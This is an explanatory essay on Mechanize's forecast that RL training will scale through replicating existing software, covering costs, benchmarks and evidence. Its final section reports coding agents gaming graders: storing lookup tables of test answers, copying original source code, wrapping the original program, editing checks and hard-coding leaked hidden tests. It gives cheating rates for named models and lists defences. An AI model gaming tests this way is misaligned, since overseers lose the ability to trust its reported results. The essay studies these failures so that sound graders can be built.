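# Mechanize's "The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL" and reward hacking in large-scale training environments

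## What does the essay predict, and how would replication training work?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts with a program, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) use it after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) forecast that developers would soon scale RL up massively by training models in thousands of varied simulated settings. They suspected that most of the new tasks would come from having models rebuild existing software, which they call replication training.

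The essay was written by the three founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that builds training environments and sells them to AI labs. Their forecast matters for safety because a model can sometimes get a good score without doing the work, and replication training would use a very large number of automatic scores.

### How RL works on a language model

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a small program that misreads dates. The model receives a prompt describing the bug, a copy of the code, and tools for editing files and running commands. It works until it declares itself finished. That complete attempt is a rollout. A grader then turns the attempt into a score, say 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. (The grader here is a set of tests. It can also be a program that compares two outputs, or a second model acting as judge.)

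A single score gives the model little to learn from, so a common method is to have it try the same task several times and compare the results. Each attempt is a rollout, and the number of rollouts is the group size. If two rollouts in a group of eight pass, the average score is 0.25, so each passing rollout is 0.75 above the average and each failing one is 0.25 below it. The update adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the passing rollouts more likely and the steps in the failing ones less likely, in proportion to those gaps. Real implementations add refinements, such as rescaling the gaps. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every gap is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks near the limit of what the model can do, and new ones as it improves.

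An RL environment is the simulated setting in which the model acts, together with its tasks. One example is a code repository with a terminal and thirty bugs to fix. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, breaks Mechanize's environments down into a prompt, a working codebase and a grader. Early on, the company described more ambitious environments that simulated whole offices, with email inboxes, Slack and web browsers. Besiroglu compared building them to "creating a very boring video game", as quoted in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

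The update depends only on the score. If the model deletes the tests that its code fails and the grader still returns a 1, training makes deleting tests more likely, just as it would have made fixing the bug more likely. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend and would not accept. Reward hacking is the form that specification gaming takes in training. Specification gaming is the broader term for satisfying the letter of an objective while missing its purpose, as when a hospital meets its target for emergency-room waiting times by keeping patients outside in ambulances.

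### The argument from GPT-3

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Before it, a developer who wanted the best result on some language task would pre-train a model on general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of that one task. Translation needed one round of fine-tuning and sentiment analysis another. GPT-3 was a much larger model of the same general kind, and it could pick up many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Researchers call this few-shot performance. Barnett and colleagues write that GPT-3 often beat carefully fine-tuned models. (That is a little generous, since fine-tuned models stayed ahead on a good many benchmarks, but scale did make task-specific fine-tuning unnecessary for a great deal of ordinary use.)

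Mechanize argues that RL is stuck where language modelling was before GPT-3. Developers pre-train a large model, then laboriously tune it on narrow tasks in specialised environments. The resulting skills generalise poorly, and performance falls off quickly outside the conditions the model saw in training. Mechanize proposes the remedy that worked for text, which is to train much more broadly. It expects a model trained across thousands of diverse environments to adapt quickly to tasks it has never seen.

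Mechanize's founders had already made a more general version of this case. According to The Decoder, they appealed to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, which is that methods using more data and computing power have eventually beaten hand-designed ones. On that view, RL algorithms are already good enough, and the shortage is in training environments. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the training would involve roughly 10,000 years' worth of human work, a figure that needs separate checking. They add that computing power accounts for most of the cost of a training run, so an RL stage as large as pre-training would be economically efficient.

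GPT-3 is good evidence that training on a wide range of text produces a wide range of language skills. Mechanize's founders argue by analogy that training on a wide range of RL environments would produce a general ability to get things done, but they offer no experiment to support this. It is still a reasonable bet. A model trained on only one kind of task can score well with habits that suit only that kind, and fewer such habits would work across thousands of kinds. However, someone could accept everything the essay says about GPT-3 and still think that RL transfers less readily than text prediction does, or that it would need far more variety than anyone can build.

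### Replication training, step by step

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the variety bottleneck by comparison with pre-training, which would be impossible if developers had to write the whole training corpus by hand for every run. Pre-training is practical because people had already written the books, articles and forum posts. RL environments mostly still have to be built, and replication training is a proposal to get around this by using software that people have already written.

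Their own example is a command-line tool for encryption and decryption, about 10,000 lines of code long. (A command-line tool is a program that a user runs by typing an instruction, with no windows or buttons.) The essay gives the ingredients of a task and the rule for scoring it. Spelled out, the procedure would go something like this:

1. Choose an existing program. Simple tools that implement obscure hashing or encryption algorithms come first, because their behaviour is easy to pin down: a file and a password go in, a scrambled file comes out.
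2. Write a detailed specification of what the program does. For the encryption tool this would cover the algorithm, the options a user can type, the layout of the output file, and what happens when the password is wrong.
3. Keep the original program as the reference implementation, the standard that the copy has to match.
4. Give the model the specification and let it write its own version, running and correcting the code as it goes.
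5. Run the copy and the original on the same inputs and compare what comes out. The result is the score, and the update follows as it would for any other task.

Encryption suits this scheme for a reason the founders don't state: a small error in a good cipher's algorithm changes nearly all of the output, so the comparison immediately exposes an almost-correct copy. But many encryption tools use fresh random numbers each time, so even the original never produces the same file twice. The grader has to allow for that, perhaps by fixing the random numbers or by checking that the original can decrypt what the copy has encrypted. Barnett and colleagues also don't say whether the model may run the original while it works. That would make the task closer to reverse engineering, and the people who build the environment would have to guard the original too.

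The arrangement is attractive because of step 5. Barnett and colleagues call the grading criteria "objective and direct". The copy either behaves identically to the reference or it doesn't, so nobody has to judge whether the code is elegant or whether a customer would like it.

They claim that work of this kind trains five skills that AI systems often lacked in mid-2025. These are reading long instructions accurately and in depth, carrying them out without errors, noticing and recovering from earlier mistakes, keeping up performance over stretches comparable to a month of human development work, and persisting through obstacles instead of settling early for a solution that merely looks "good enough". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) had made matching complaints two months earlier, when they announced the company. They said that models were unreliable, coped badly with long contexts, and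 could not carry out long-term plans without going off course. Replicating a 10,000-line program with a strict answer key looks like decent practice in these skills, since one unnoticed early error can ruin everything built on top of it.

The founders argue that tasks will be plentiful because software, like natural language, is abundant on the internet. A task can involve copying a whole product or just one feature. They expect the method to extend from small tools to websites, professional software and games. Mechanize has since built at least one test that closely resembles this. According to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company released GBA Eval in May 2026. It gives a coding agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, meaning a program that imitates the handheld games console closely enough to run its software.

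The parallel with pre-training is looser than it first appears, though. Text comes with its own answer key, because the correct next word is already on the page. An existing program supplies the correct output for any input one cares to try, which is a lot, but it doesn't tell anyone which inputs to try, and it often arrives without a specification good enough to work from. So there may be millions of programs available and still far fewer usable tasks. (Mechanize took up the cost of producing a task in a later essay.)

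### What the founders concede

Barnett and colleagues concede that effective and comprehensive tests are hard to produce and take substantial engineering effort. This is in tension with the claim that grading is clear-cut. "Behaves identically" is an objective standard, but it covers every possible input, and a grader can try only some of them. The reliability of the grade therefore depends on how well someone chooses those inputs.

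They also admit that the tasks are somewhat artificial, since programmers seldom have to copy existing software exactly. Exceptions include moving software to a new kind of machine, replacing an ageing system, and producing a "clean-room" version, which programmers write from a description without looking at the original code. In most software work, a large part of the job is finding out what the customer wants.

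They also doubt that replication training will be the final step to automating all labour. They think it might produce systems that can complete very complex projects from precise design specifications, but they expect those systems to fall short of people at open-ended work, and think they may not be good at high-level management or at planning outside narrow areas of software. They describe the method as a bridge to whatever comes next. This is consistent with the founders' timelines, which are slower than the company's ambitions might suggest. The Decoder reports that Barnett thought AI able to do any computer-based job might take 10 to 20 years, and that Besiroglu and Erdil thought it might take 20 to 30.

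Replication training covers only work that can be checked against a known answer, which is far less than Mechanize aims to cover. In the launch announcement, Barnett and colleagues promised environments for tasks that "lack clear criteria for success", for coordinating with other people, and for changing priorities when something interrupts. A replication task has a very clear criterion for success, and in the basic version the model works alone to a fixed brief.

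The essay never mentions reward hacking, by that name or any other. The closest it comes is the fifth skill, not settling for work that only looks finished. The founders treat this as a weakness in current models that training will correct, but training will correct it only if the grader can distinguish finished work from work that looks finished. Otherwise, the same training strengthens the habit it was supposed to remove. The omission doesn't show that the founders had never considered this problem, since the essay is short and Mechanize discussed it in later writing. But the published forecast accounts only for the engineering effort of writing tests, and not for what a model might learn from flawed ones.

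### Mechanize's stake in the forecast

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil came from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI and measures what models can do. Besiroglu co-founded it. They launched Mechanize in April 2025 with the stated aim of enabling "the full automation of the economy". Barnett and colleagues put the potential market at roughly $60 trillion a year, the total that workers around the world earn. Dina explains that software came first because code can be graded.

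Mechanize's business was selling RL environments, and its essay predicts that AI labs will need vastly more of them. The essay ends with an advertisement for engineers to build them. Mechanize gains if labs and investors believe the forecast, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to reject it. People who expect a shortage of something often start a company to supply it, and the founders' willingness to stake their careers on the idea suggests that they believed it.

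Investors and at least one large customer have taken Mechanize seriously. The company raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, selling a little under 2% of itself. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, a company tracker, dates the announcement to 24 April 2026. In early August, Business Insider reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, three times that valuation. Google would hire some of the roughly 35 staff and license the technology non-exclusively, so Mechanize could keep selling to others. Both companies declined to comment, according to Dina. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) says Google was interested because its coding agents had a weaker reputation than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

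The outcome is less well documented. According to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese article of 12 September that relays Business Insider, Google has completed the deal. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile shows that he moved to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi. The article gives no final price, so the $1.5 billion remains a figure from the negotiations.

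The deal is weak evidence about whether the forecast is right. Google evidently wanted people who know how to train and test coding models. But 新浪网 also reports that the recruits work mainly on mid-training, a stage that usually falls between pre-training and RL, which suggests that Google was not paying $1.5 billion for replication training.

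## Do the essay's numbers hold, and has the forecast come true?

Barnett and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 10,000 years from a single reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. They estimated how much human work its training problems represented and how much computing its RL stage used, then scaled both up to the size of a frontier pre-training run.

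### From six years to 10,000

Mechanize assumes that R1 trained on 600,000 maths problems, each of which would take a person five minutes. That comes to 50,000 hours, or about six years at 8,760 hours a year. Mechanize estimates that R1's RL stage used 6 × 10²³ operations (individual additions and multiplications) and that a future one would use 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. If nothing else about the training changes, a thousand times the computing requires tasks that would take people a thousand times as long in total. That gives roughly 6,000 years, which Mechanize rounds up to 10,000 because it claims only the right order of magnitude.

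The condition that nothing else changes matters a lot. A lab that makes 64 attempts at each task instead of 16 uses four times the compute per task, so it needs only a quarter as many tasks to use up a given compute budget. Barnett and colleagues admit that they have little data on whether the number of attempts per task will grow or shrink.

The essay's years also count all 24 hours of each day. Someone with a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year, so 10,000 of these years are about 44,000 working years. The essay compares its total with the video game GTA V, Windows Server 2008 and Red Hat Linux 7.1, each of which it puts at around 10,000 years of human effort. Those estimates are presumably in working years, in which case the training would take about four times the effort of each project. This does little harm to the argument, but the total in hours, about 88 million, is a better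 starting point for budgeting tasks.

### What R1 actually used

The figure of 600,000 problems is a mistake. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports about 600,000 reasoning samples, but DeepSeek used them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers. A partly trained model answered each question several times and DeepSeek kept the correct answers, so one question can appear repeatedly. Over a third of the samples aren't maths. DeepSeek's table of RL data lists about 80,000 reasoning problems in maths, coding, science and logic, plus 66,000 general prompts. That count is uncertain, because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version that learned by RL alone, for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and counted that as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions.

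The computing figure is too high as well. It matches the estimate in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which came out before DeepSeek had published its group size or the number of questions per step. Epoch took a group size of 64 and 1,024 questions per step from DeepSeek's earlier work, and called this its biggest source of uncertainty. The true values were 16 and 32, so each step had 512 rollouts instead of the 65,536 Epoch had assumed.

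DeepSeek's GPU-hours provide a cross-check on R1-Zero's compute. Pre-training the underlying model took 2.66 million GPU-hours for about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, which at the same rate would be 1.1 × 10²³ operations. The real number is probably lower, because RL tends to use chips less efficiently than pre-training does.

| | Barnett and colleagues | Reworked from DeepSeek-AI's figures |
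|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 600,000 | 80,000 or 208,000 |
| Task-time at five minutes each | 5.7 years | 0.8 or 2.0 years |
| Computing in the RL stage | 6 × 10²³ | about 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Task-time needed for 6 × 10²⁶ | about 6,000 years | about 4,000 or 11,000 years |

The two errors largely cancel. R1 had fewer problems than the founders thought, but it also used less computing, so the jump to 6 × 10²⁶ is bigger. Their order of magnitude survives, partly by luck. It could still be several times too low if R1-Zero used much less computing than the chip time suggests, and five minutes per problem was only ever a guess. (A hard competitive-programming problem can easily take an hour.)

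Labs may not need an RL stage of that size. In December 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Even if all of those operations had gone into RL, they would correspond to less than 1,000 years of task-time under the essay's scaling. The founders could still be right that RL will use as much compute as pre-training, since pre-training for these models was evidently also smaller than they assumed. But Anthropic advanced the frontier with far less compute than 10,000 years of task-time would require.

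### What a task should cost

Two months after the forecast, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, considered how much labs should pay for each task. They reported that one attempt at a frontier task already used about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they expected this to reach 500,000 within a year. They valued tokens at $15 per million, the price customers paid for xAI's Grok 4, because a lab that uses its chips for training can't sell the output those chips would otherwise produce. At that price, an attempt that uses 500,000 tokens costs $7.50. A training run that makes 64 attempts at each task therefore spends $480 per task, and a lab that uses the task in five runs spends $2,400 on it.

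Erdil and colleagues concluded that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, since a shoddy $100 task would waste $2,400 of computing. They compare this to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari, but good tyres still cost a tiny fraction of what a Ferrari costs. A lab can need both good tasks and a lot of computing without having to spend similar amounts on each. The right split depends on how much a task improves when a lab spends another $1,000 on it, and the essay gives no figures for that.

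Mechanize attributes the 64 attempts to R1, but R1 used 16. With 16, the cost falls to $120 per run and $600 over five runs. However, 64 may be closer to what labs do now. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several said that a useful task should produce at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

The follow-up also shifts the emphasis from quantity to quality. In June the founders stressed how much software there was to copy. By August they expected labs to move from cheap contractors and tasks that programs generate in bulk to tasks that full-time experts craft individually after months of building up context. The two positions are compatible if existing software provides the answer key and experts write the specifications and tests. But each task would then be expensive, which removes much of the appeal of copying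 existing software.

Prices have moved some way towards the prediction. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and rarely $20,000 for especially complex software tasks. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

At these prices, the forecast's 88 million hours would cost roughly $0.4 billion to $4.4 billion if divided into about 2.2 million tasks of 40 hours each. Anthropic's reported budget falls inside that range. The estimate is probably too low, because a typical $200 task is unlikely to contain a week of human work. At $20,000 per task, the total would be $44 billion. Short tasks would raise the cost further, because filling the same hours with five-minute problems would take about a billion of them. So the plan is affordable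 only if tasks are long and cheap for their length, which is a decent argument for replicating whole programs.

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) agreed that labs would spend heavily on environments. In the comments, he thought that Erdil and colleagues had overstated spending on the average environment by perhaps a factor of ten or more. Labs also train on many smaller tasks, and the price customers pay for tokens may be three times what the computing costs. Good environments are also harder for labs to buy quickly than more chips. The budgets so far fit this view. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and they expect spending on computing to far exceed spending on environments even at Anthropic, a smaller company.

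### Would better environments bring a leap?

Greenblatt's main objection applies to the word "moment". Labs had been improving their environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and Greenblatt thinks a substantial part of the progress in those years came from this. Further improvement therefore helps sustain the trend, and would have to be unusually large to push progress above it. Greenblatt counts perhaps two breakthroughs in 20 years of AI that clearly broke the trend, including the scaling of pre-training that led to GPT-3. Better environments could matter enormously without breaking the trend. The objection weakens the analogy to GPT-3 more than the forecast, since Barnett and colleagues never say how sudden the change should be.

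Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that RL can supply the breadth. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares how much a model can learn from each token it produces. In pre-training, every token comes with a correct answer, which provides at most 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits later. An RL attempt graded pass or fail provides at most one bit, however long it is. If the model passes with probability *p*, the information is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which reaches one bit when *p* is a half. At a pass rate of 2 to 3%, about the lowest that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, it is under 0.2 bits.

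Ord guesses that one attempt at a task that would take a person an hour and a half uses about a million tokens, so the model gets at most a millionth of a bit of information per token. He hypothesizes that RL will make models very good at whatever labs choose to train, with less of the unplanned improvement in other areas that came with GPT-3. DeepMind's game-playing systems are a precedent, since training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another.

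Ord presents these figures as upper limits and notes that partial credit could raise them. Vetto, a company that builds replication tasks, points out in *ProgramBench Vetted* that such tasks suit partial credit well. A program with 770 tests has 771 possible scores, so a score could carry up to 9.6 bits. Under the original essay's rule, a copy either matches or doesn't, which gives at most one bit. A few bits may also improve a model a lot if pre-training has already given it the ability and RL only has to bring it out.

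Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related piece by Ord, argues that there is little public data on RL scaling and that better algorithms and environments have probably improved its returns. This is a fair point about cost, but it leaves open whether the skills generalize to other tasks.

### Have labs reached the predicted scale?

"Thousands of environments" is an easy target because, as Barber and Denain explain, a coding environment often contains just one task. DeepSeek's RL data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real software projects, so by a loose count R1 had met the target before the founders made their forecast. But the founders wanted variety, and those problems are all the same kind of work.

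Labs seem to be buying a wider variety of RL environments. Maths and coding came first, and Barber and Denain found rapid growth in office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. These purchases are good evidence for the direction of the forecast but not for its size, since the sellers often can't see how a lab uses what it buys. Some labs run the environments to collect good example solutions, which they use for supervised training instead of RL.

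### Can models rebuild software, and do labs train them to?

Models have become good at replication. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with the evaluation organisation METR, tests whether they can rebuild 25 programs, including cryptography and compression tools. The model gets documentation and some of the tests, and it can run the original program, but it can't read the program's code or use the internet. Its copy must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including held-out tests that it can't see while it works. On average, 34% of the tests are held out.

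Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Gotree is larger than the 10,000-line program in the founders' example, and Epoch's estimate is roughly in line with the month of work they had in mind. The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which still counts as a failure under the benchmark's strict rule.

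The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that in the first results, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. No model solved any of the largest programs, although one attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30% of tasks. Its current leaderboard drops the small programs and allows ten billion tokens per attempt, so Epoch AI warns against comparing the new scores with the earlier ones.

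The programs are open source, so the models' pre-training data probably included some of the original code. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others that they had memorised. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the result, but it may have helped.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark, produced almost the opposite result. In May 2026, it tested nine models on rebuilding 200 programs, and no model fully solved any of them. The best model, again Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

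Much of the gap comes from whether the model could see any tests and how long it worked. MirrorCode lets a model run the visible tests without limit, while ProgramBench provides none. Yang and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps and six hours per program, but Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls and $3.81. It usually stopped far short of the step limit, with no failing test to show that the work was unfinished. That looks like settling for "good enough", the habit that Barnett and colleagues hoped replication training would correct.

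The results also depend on the choice of programs and tests. ProgramBench includes very large programs such as the video tool FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. Yang and colleagues audited their tests and found none that relied on undocumented commands. Vetto also audited the released tasks, found failures, and built a revised set with extra checks for duplicated tests, faulty environments and unfairness. ProgramBench's zero is therefore weaker evidence about the models' ability than it seems, and those models are no longer the best available.

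These scores don't show how the models learned to do this. Opus 4.7 could have picked up the skill from ordinary coding tasks. Yang and colleagues write that their method for making tasks can also generate training data, and Vetto recommends such tasks for RL, but neither shows that a leading lab trains on them. Barber and Denain's account of the market doesn't mention replication training. The copying they describe is mostly done by people, who build replicas of Slack or Airbnb for models to practise using. The founders' prediction that models would become able to rebuild substantial programs has held up well, but their prediction that replication would be the main source of RL tasks remains unconfirmed.

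### Do the skills transfer?

The essay's boldest claim is that varied training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on ten, a hundred and a thousand kinds of task, using the same amount of compute for each copy, then compare them on kinds of task that none had trained on. Published scores give a much rougher idea of whether the claim is true.

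R1's results support the founders' complaint about narrow training. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base, its rating on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, rose from 1,134 to 2,029. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which uses bugs from real software projects, rose only from 42% to 49%. DeepSeek-AI attributes the smaller gain to a shortage of engineering tasks in its RL data. R1 differed from V3 in other ways too, so this isn't a clean comparison, but both the founders and Ord would expect large gains on tasks similar to the training tasks and small gains on less similar ones. They disagree about whether more varied training would fix the problem.

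Current models have trained on far more, and their skills are still uneven. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. If benchmark skill carried over evenly to unfamiliar work, the gap should be smaller. This is evidence against the idea that RL has already had its GPT-3 moment. It is weaker evidence against the forecast itself, because nobody outside the labs knows how varied either model's training was.

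## How can a model pass the grader without doing the task?

In the essay, a copy must behave identically to the original program, but a grader can check this on only some of the possible inputs. A model can sometimes match the original on the tested inputs without building the program.

Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with programs like hashing tools, which turn any file into a short fingerprint. Suppose the model can see all 100 of the grader's test files and their correct fingerprints. A genuine solution implements the algorithm, while a fake one stores the 100 answers in a table, recognises which file it has received and prints the matching fingerprint. Both score 100 out of 100, so training reinforces both equally.

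With 50 more held-out tests on files the model never sees, the genuine program passes all 150 tests, but the table still passes only 100. The table has no entries for the new files, and the chance of guessing even one 256-bit fingerprint is negligible.

Held-out tests are less likely to catch a program that is nearly right. If a copy gives the wrong output on 1% of the inputs the grader draws from, it passes 50 held-out tests about 60% of the time and 300 tests about 5% of the time. These odds hold only if the tests resemble the inputs that matter. SHA-256, a common hashing algorithm, processes a file in 64-byte blocks and needs an extra block at the end for about one in eight file lengths. A copy that omits this step would pass a test set of short passwords but give the wrong hash for about an eighth of ordinary files.

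Coding agents do build lookup tables. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, with visible tests of single features and held-out tests that combined them. One task was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure that chose between versions picked the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, and RL on those tests would favour it for the same reason.

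Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't handle columns from a second table. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the two scores as reward hacking. That definition is too broad, because an agent may simply have fallen short, but a grader with only the visible tests would reward both kinds of failure. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The fit is loose, but the trend counts against a plan that depends on copying large programs.

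### Four shortcuts and their defences

Storing answers is one of four main shortcuts on a replication task.

| Shortcut | With the hashing tool | Defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the answers to visible tests | A table of 100 fingerprints | Held-out tests | Errors on inputs that nobody tests |
| Reuse the original source code | Download the code, or recall it from pre-training | Block the internet and remove leftover code | Code that the model remembers |
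| Run the original program | A short script that hands each file to the original | Grade on a machine without the original | Other installed software that does the same job |
| Alter the grader | Edit the comparison so that it always passes | Grade somewhere the model can't reach | Mistakes in the comparison itself |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses two broader categories. "Solution contamination" means finding information that gives away the answer, such as the original source code. "Grader gaming" means exploiting a gap in the scoring, as the lookup table does. CAISI's own evaluation logs record models looking up newer versions of the code, disabling checks and adding logic for particular tests.

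A careful builder can close most of these gaps. MirrorCode combines held-out tests with grading on a separate machine that lacks the original program, and an agent that Epoch AI told to cheat failed to do so. Remembered code is much harder to deal with. A program the model reproduces from memory may work perfectly and so pass any test of its behaviour, but the model has practised recall instead of the long, careful work that Mechanize wants to train.

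Yang and colleagues tried to limit recall on ProgramBench by making models write in a different language from the original. Scores fell noticeably for two Claude models but rose for all three GPT models. These mixed results don't show how much recall helped, partly because changing the language also changes how hard the task is. Unpublished programs would limit recall better, but Mechanize's plan is attractive largely because so much software is already public.

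### What models have tried

Yang and colleagues also reran ProgramBench with internet access, but told the models not to look up the source code. Nine AI judges reviewed each attempt. A majority of the judges found cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. In most of the flagged attempts, the model had obtained source code by copying the project from GitHub or by installing the program and reading the files this left on the machine. In early trials, models occasionally submitted a thin wrapper around the original program.

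For the three models that cheated often, the judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of tasks. Many of the disagreements were about third-party libraries that the original program used. On one task, five judges thought that reading this code was cheating and four thought it was legitimate. Yang and colleagues stopped trying to detect cheating and blocked internet access instead. They also wiped the project's history, made the original program unreadable and deleted any copy of it before grading. If a lab relied on AI judges in training, their disagreements would directly affect the reward.

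Blocking shortcuts doesn't stop models from trying them. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, ran 1,300 attempts at 20 long tasks, many of which involved rebuilding or translating existing software. In 13.8% of attempts, the model did something that looked like the start of an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear one. These attempts clustered on the reconstruction tasks. GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

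None of the 132 submitted exploits earned any reward. This is encouraging, but it covers only the exploits that Desai and colleagues detected, and they describe their rates as lower bounds. They also took unusual care, having an adversarial agent look for ways to cheat on each task before they accepted it. Other builders evidently take less care, since Desai and colleagues cite a finding that more than 15% of tasks across five similar benchmarks had hackable graders.

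Held-out tests can leak, too. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes an agent that found a web page containing a benchmark's hidden tests and the correct fix. Another got hold of hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they required.

### How often can a wrong answer pass?

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried to measure this on bug-fixing tasks, which, like replication tasks, are graded with a finite set of tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches (proposed code changes) that were meant to be wrong but still pass the project's tests, then ran those tests on them.

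Rajan reports that at least one such patch passed on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (28.5%). Nine of these tasks were passed in the first round of patches, and the other five after Claude had seen logs of its failures. Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of more than 4,500 bug-fixing tasks, and gave Claude one try at each. Claude's patch passed on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result (25%).

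These are small samples from a single author. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and from 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym. The 49 SWE-bench tasks came from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so they are weak evidence about the other ten. Rajan counts a task as hackable when a patch that Claude intended to be wrong passes, without requiring separate proof that the patch is wrong, which could overstate the rates. But a stronger model or more attempts would probably have broken more tasks.

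Rajan then looked at 134 published sets of SWE-bench Verified results. Among tasks that human developers had rated as similarly difficult, models scored 14 percentage points higher on the hackable ones. Scores were higher on the hackable tasks in 123 of the 134 sets, which Rajan takes as evidence that models do produce wrong answers that pass. But every model faced the same 14 hackable tasks and 35 others. If those 14 were easier in some way that the ratings missed, nearly every model would show the gap, and adding more models wouldn't rule out this explanation. Weak tests also let honest mistakes through, so a higher score need not involve any attempt to cheat.

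If the 25% rate held across 10,000 tasks, 2,500 of them would accept some wrong answer. A model wouldn't necessarily learn to exploit them all. Rajan's attacker was looking for wrong patches, while a model in training may be trying to fix the bug, and RL can reinforce a shortcut only after a rollout has found it. If each rollout on a hackable task had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one, a single pass through the data with 64 rollouts per task would find a hack on about 155 of the 2,500 tasks. At 1 in 100, it would find one on nearly 1,200.

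Each time a model passes the grader without doing the task, training makes similar behaviour more likely. A trick that works on many tasks, such as editing the tests, would get far more reinforcement than one that depends on a quirk of a single program. The number of weak graders therefore matters less than how many share the same weakness.

### When correct work fails

Graders also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites OpenAI's announcement in February 2026 that 59.4% of failed tasks on SWE-bench Verified had flawed tests. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026), a post for Mechanize by a different Yang, describes these as tests that would reject correct solutions. Mechanize's guide for job applicants, *What working at Mechanize is like*, gives the example of a grader that required a particular parameter name the model had no way of knowing.

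Exact copying makes this fault easy to introduce, since the original program's output may depend on a rounding quirk or a bug. ProgramBench lets tests check any repeatable behaviour of the original, because the model can run the original and see what it does. This is reasonable, but it wouldn't apply to a task where the model gets only a written specification.

Unfair tests also make hacking worse. If no genuine solution can pass, only rollouts that get around the test score, so the update reinforces only those. Adding stricter tests to prevent cheating can therefore encourage it if the tests also reject genuine solutions.

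### What careful grading takes

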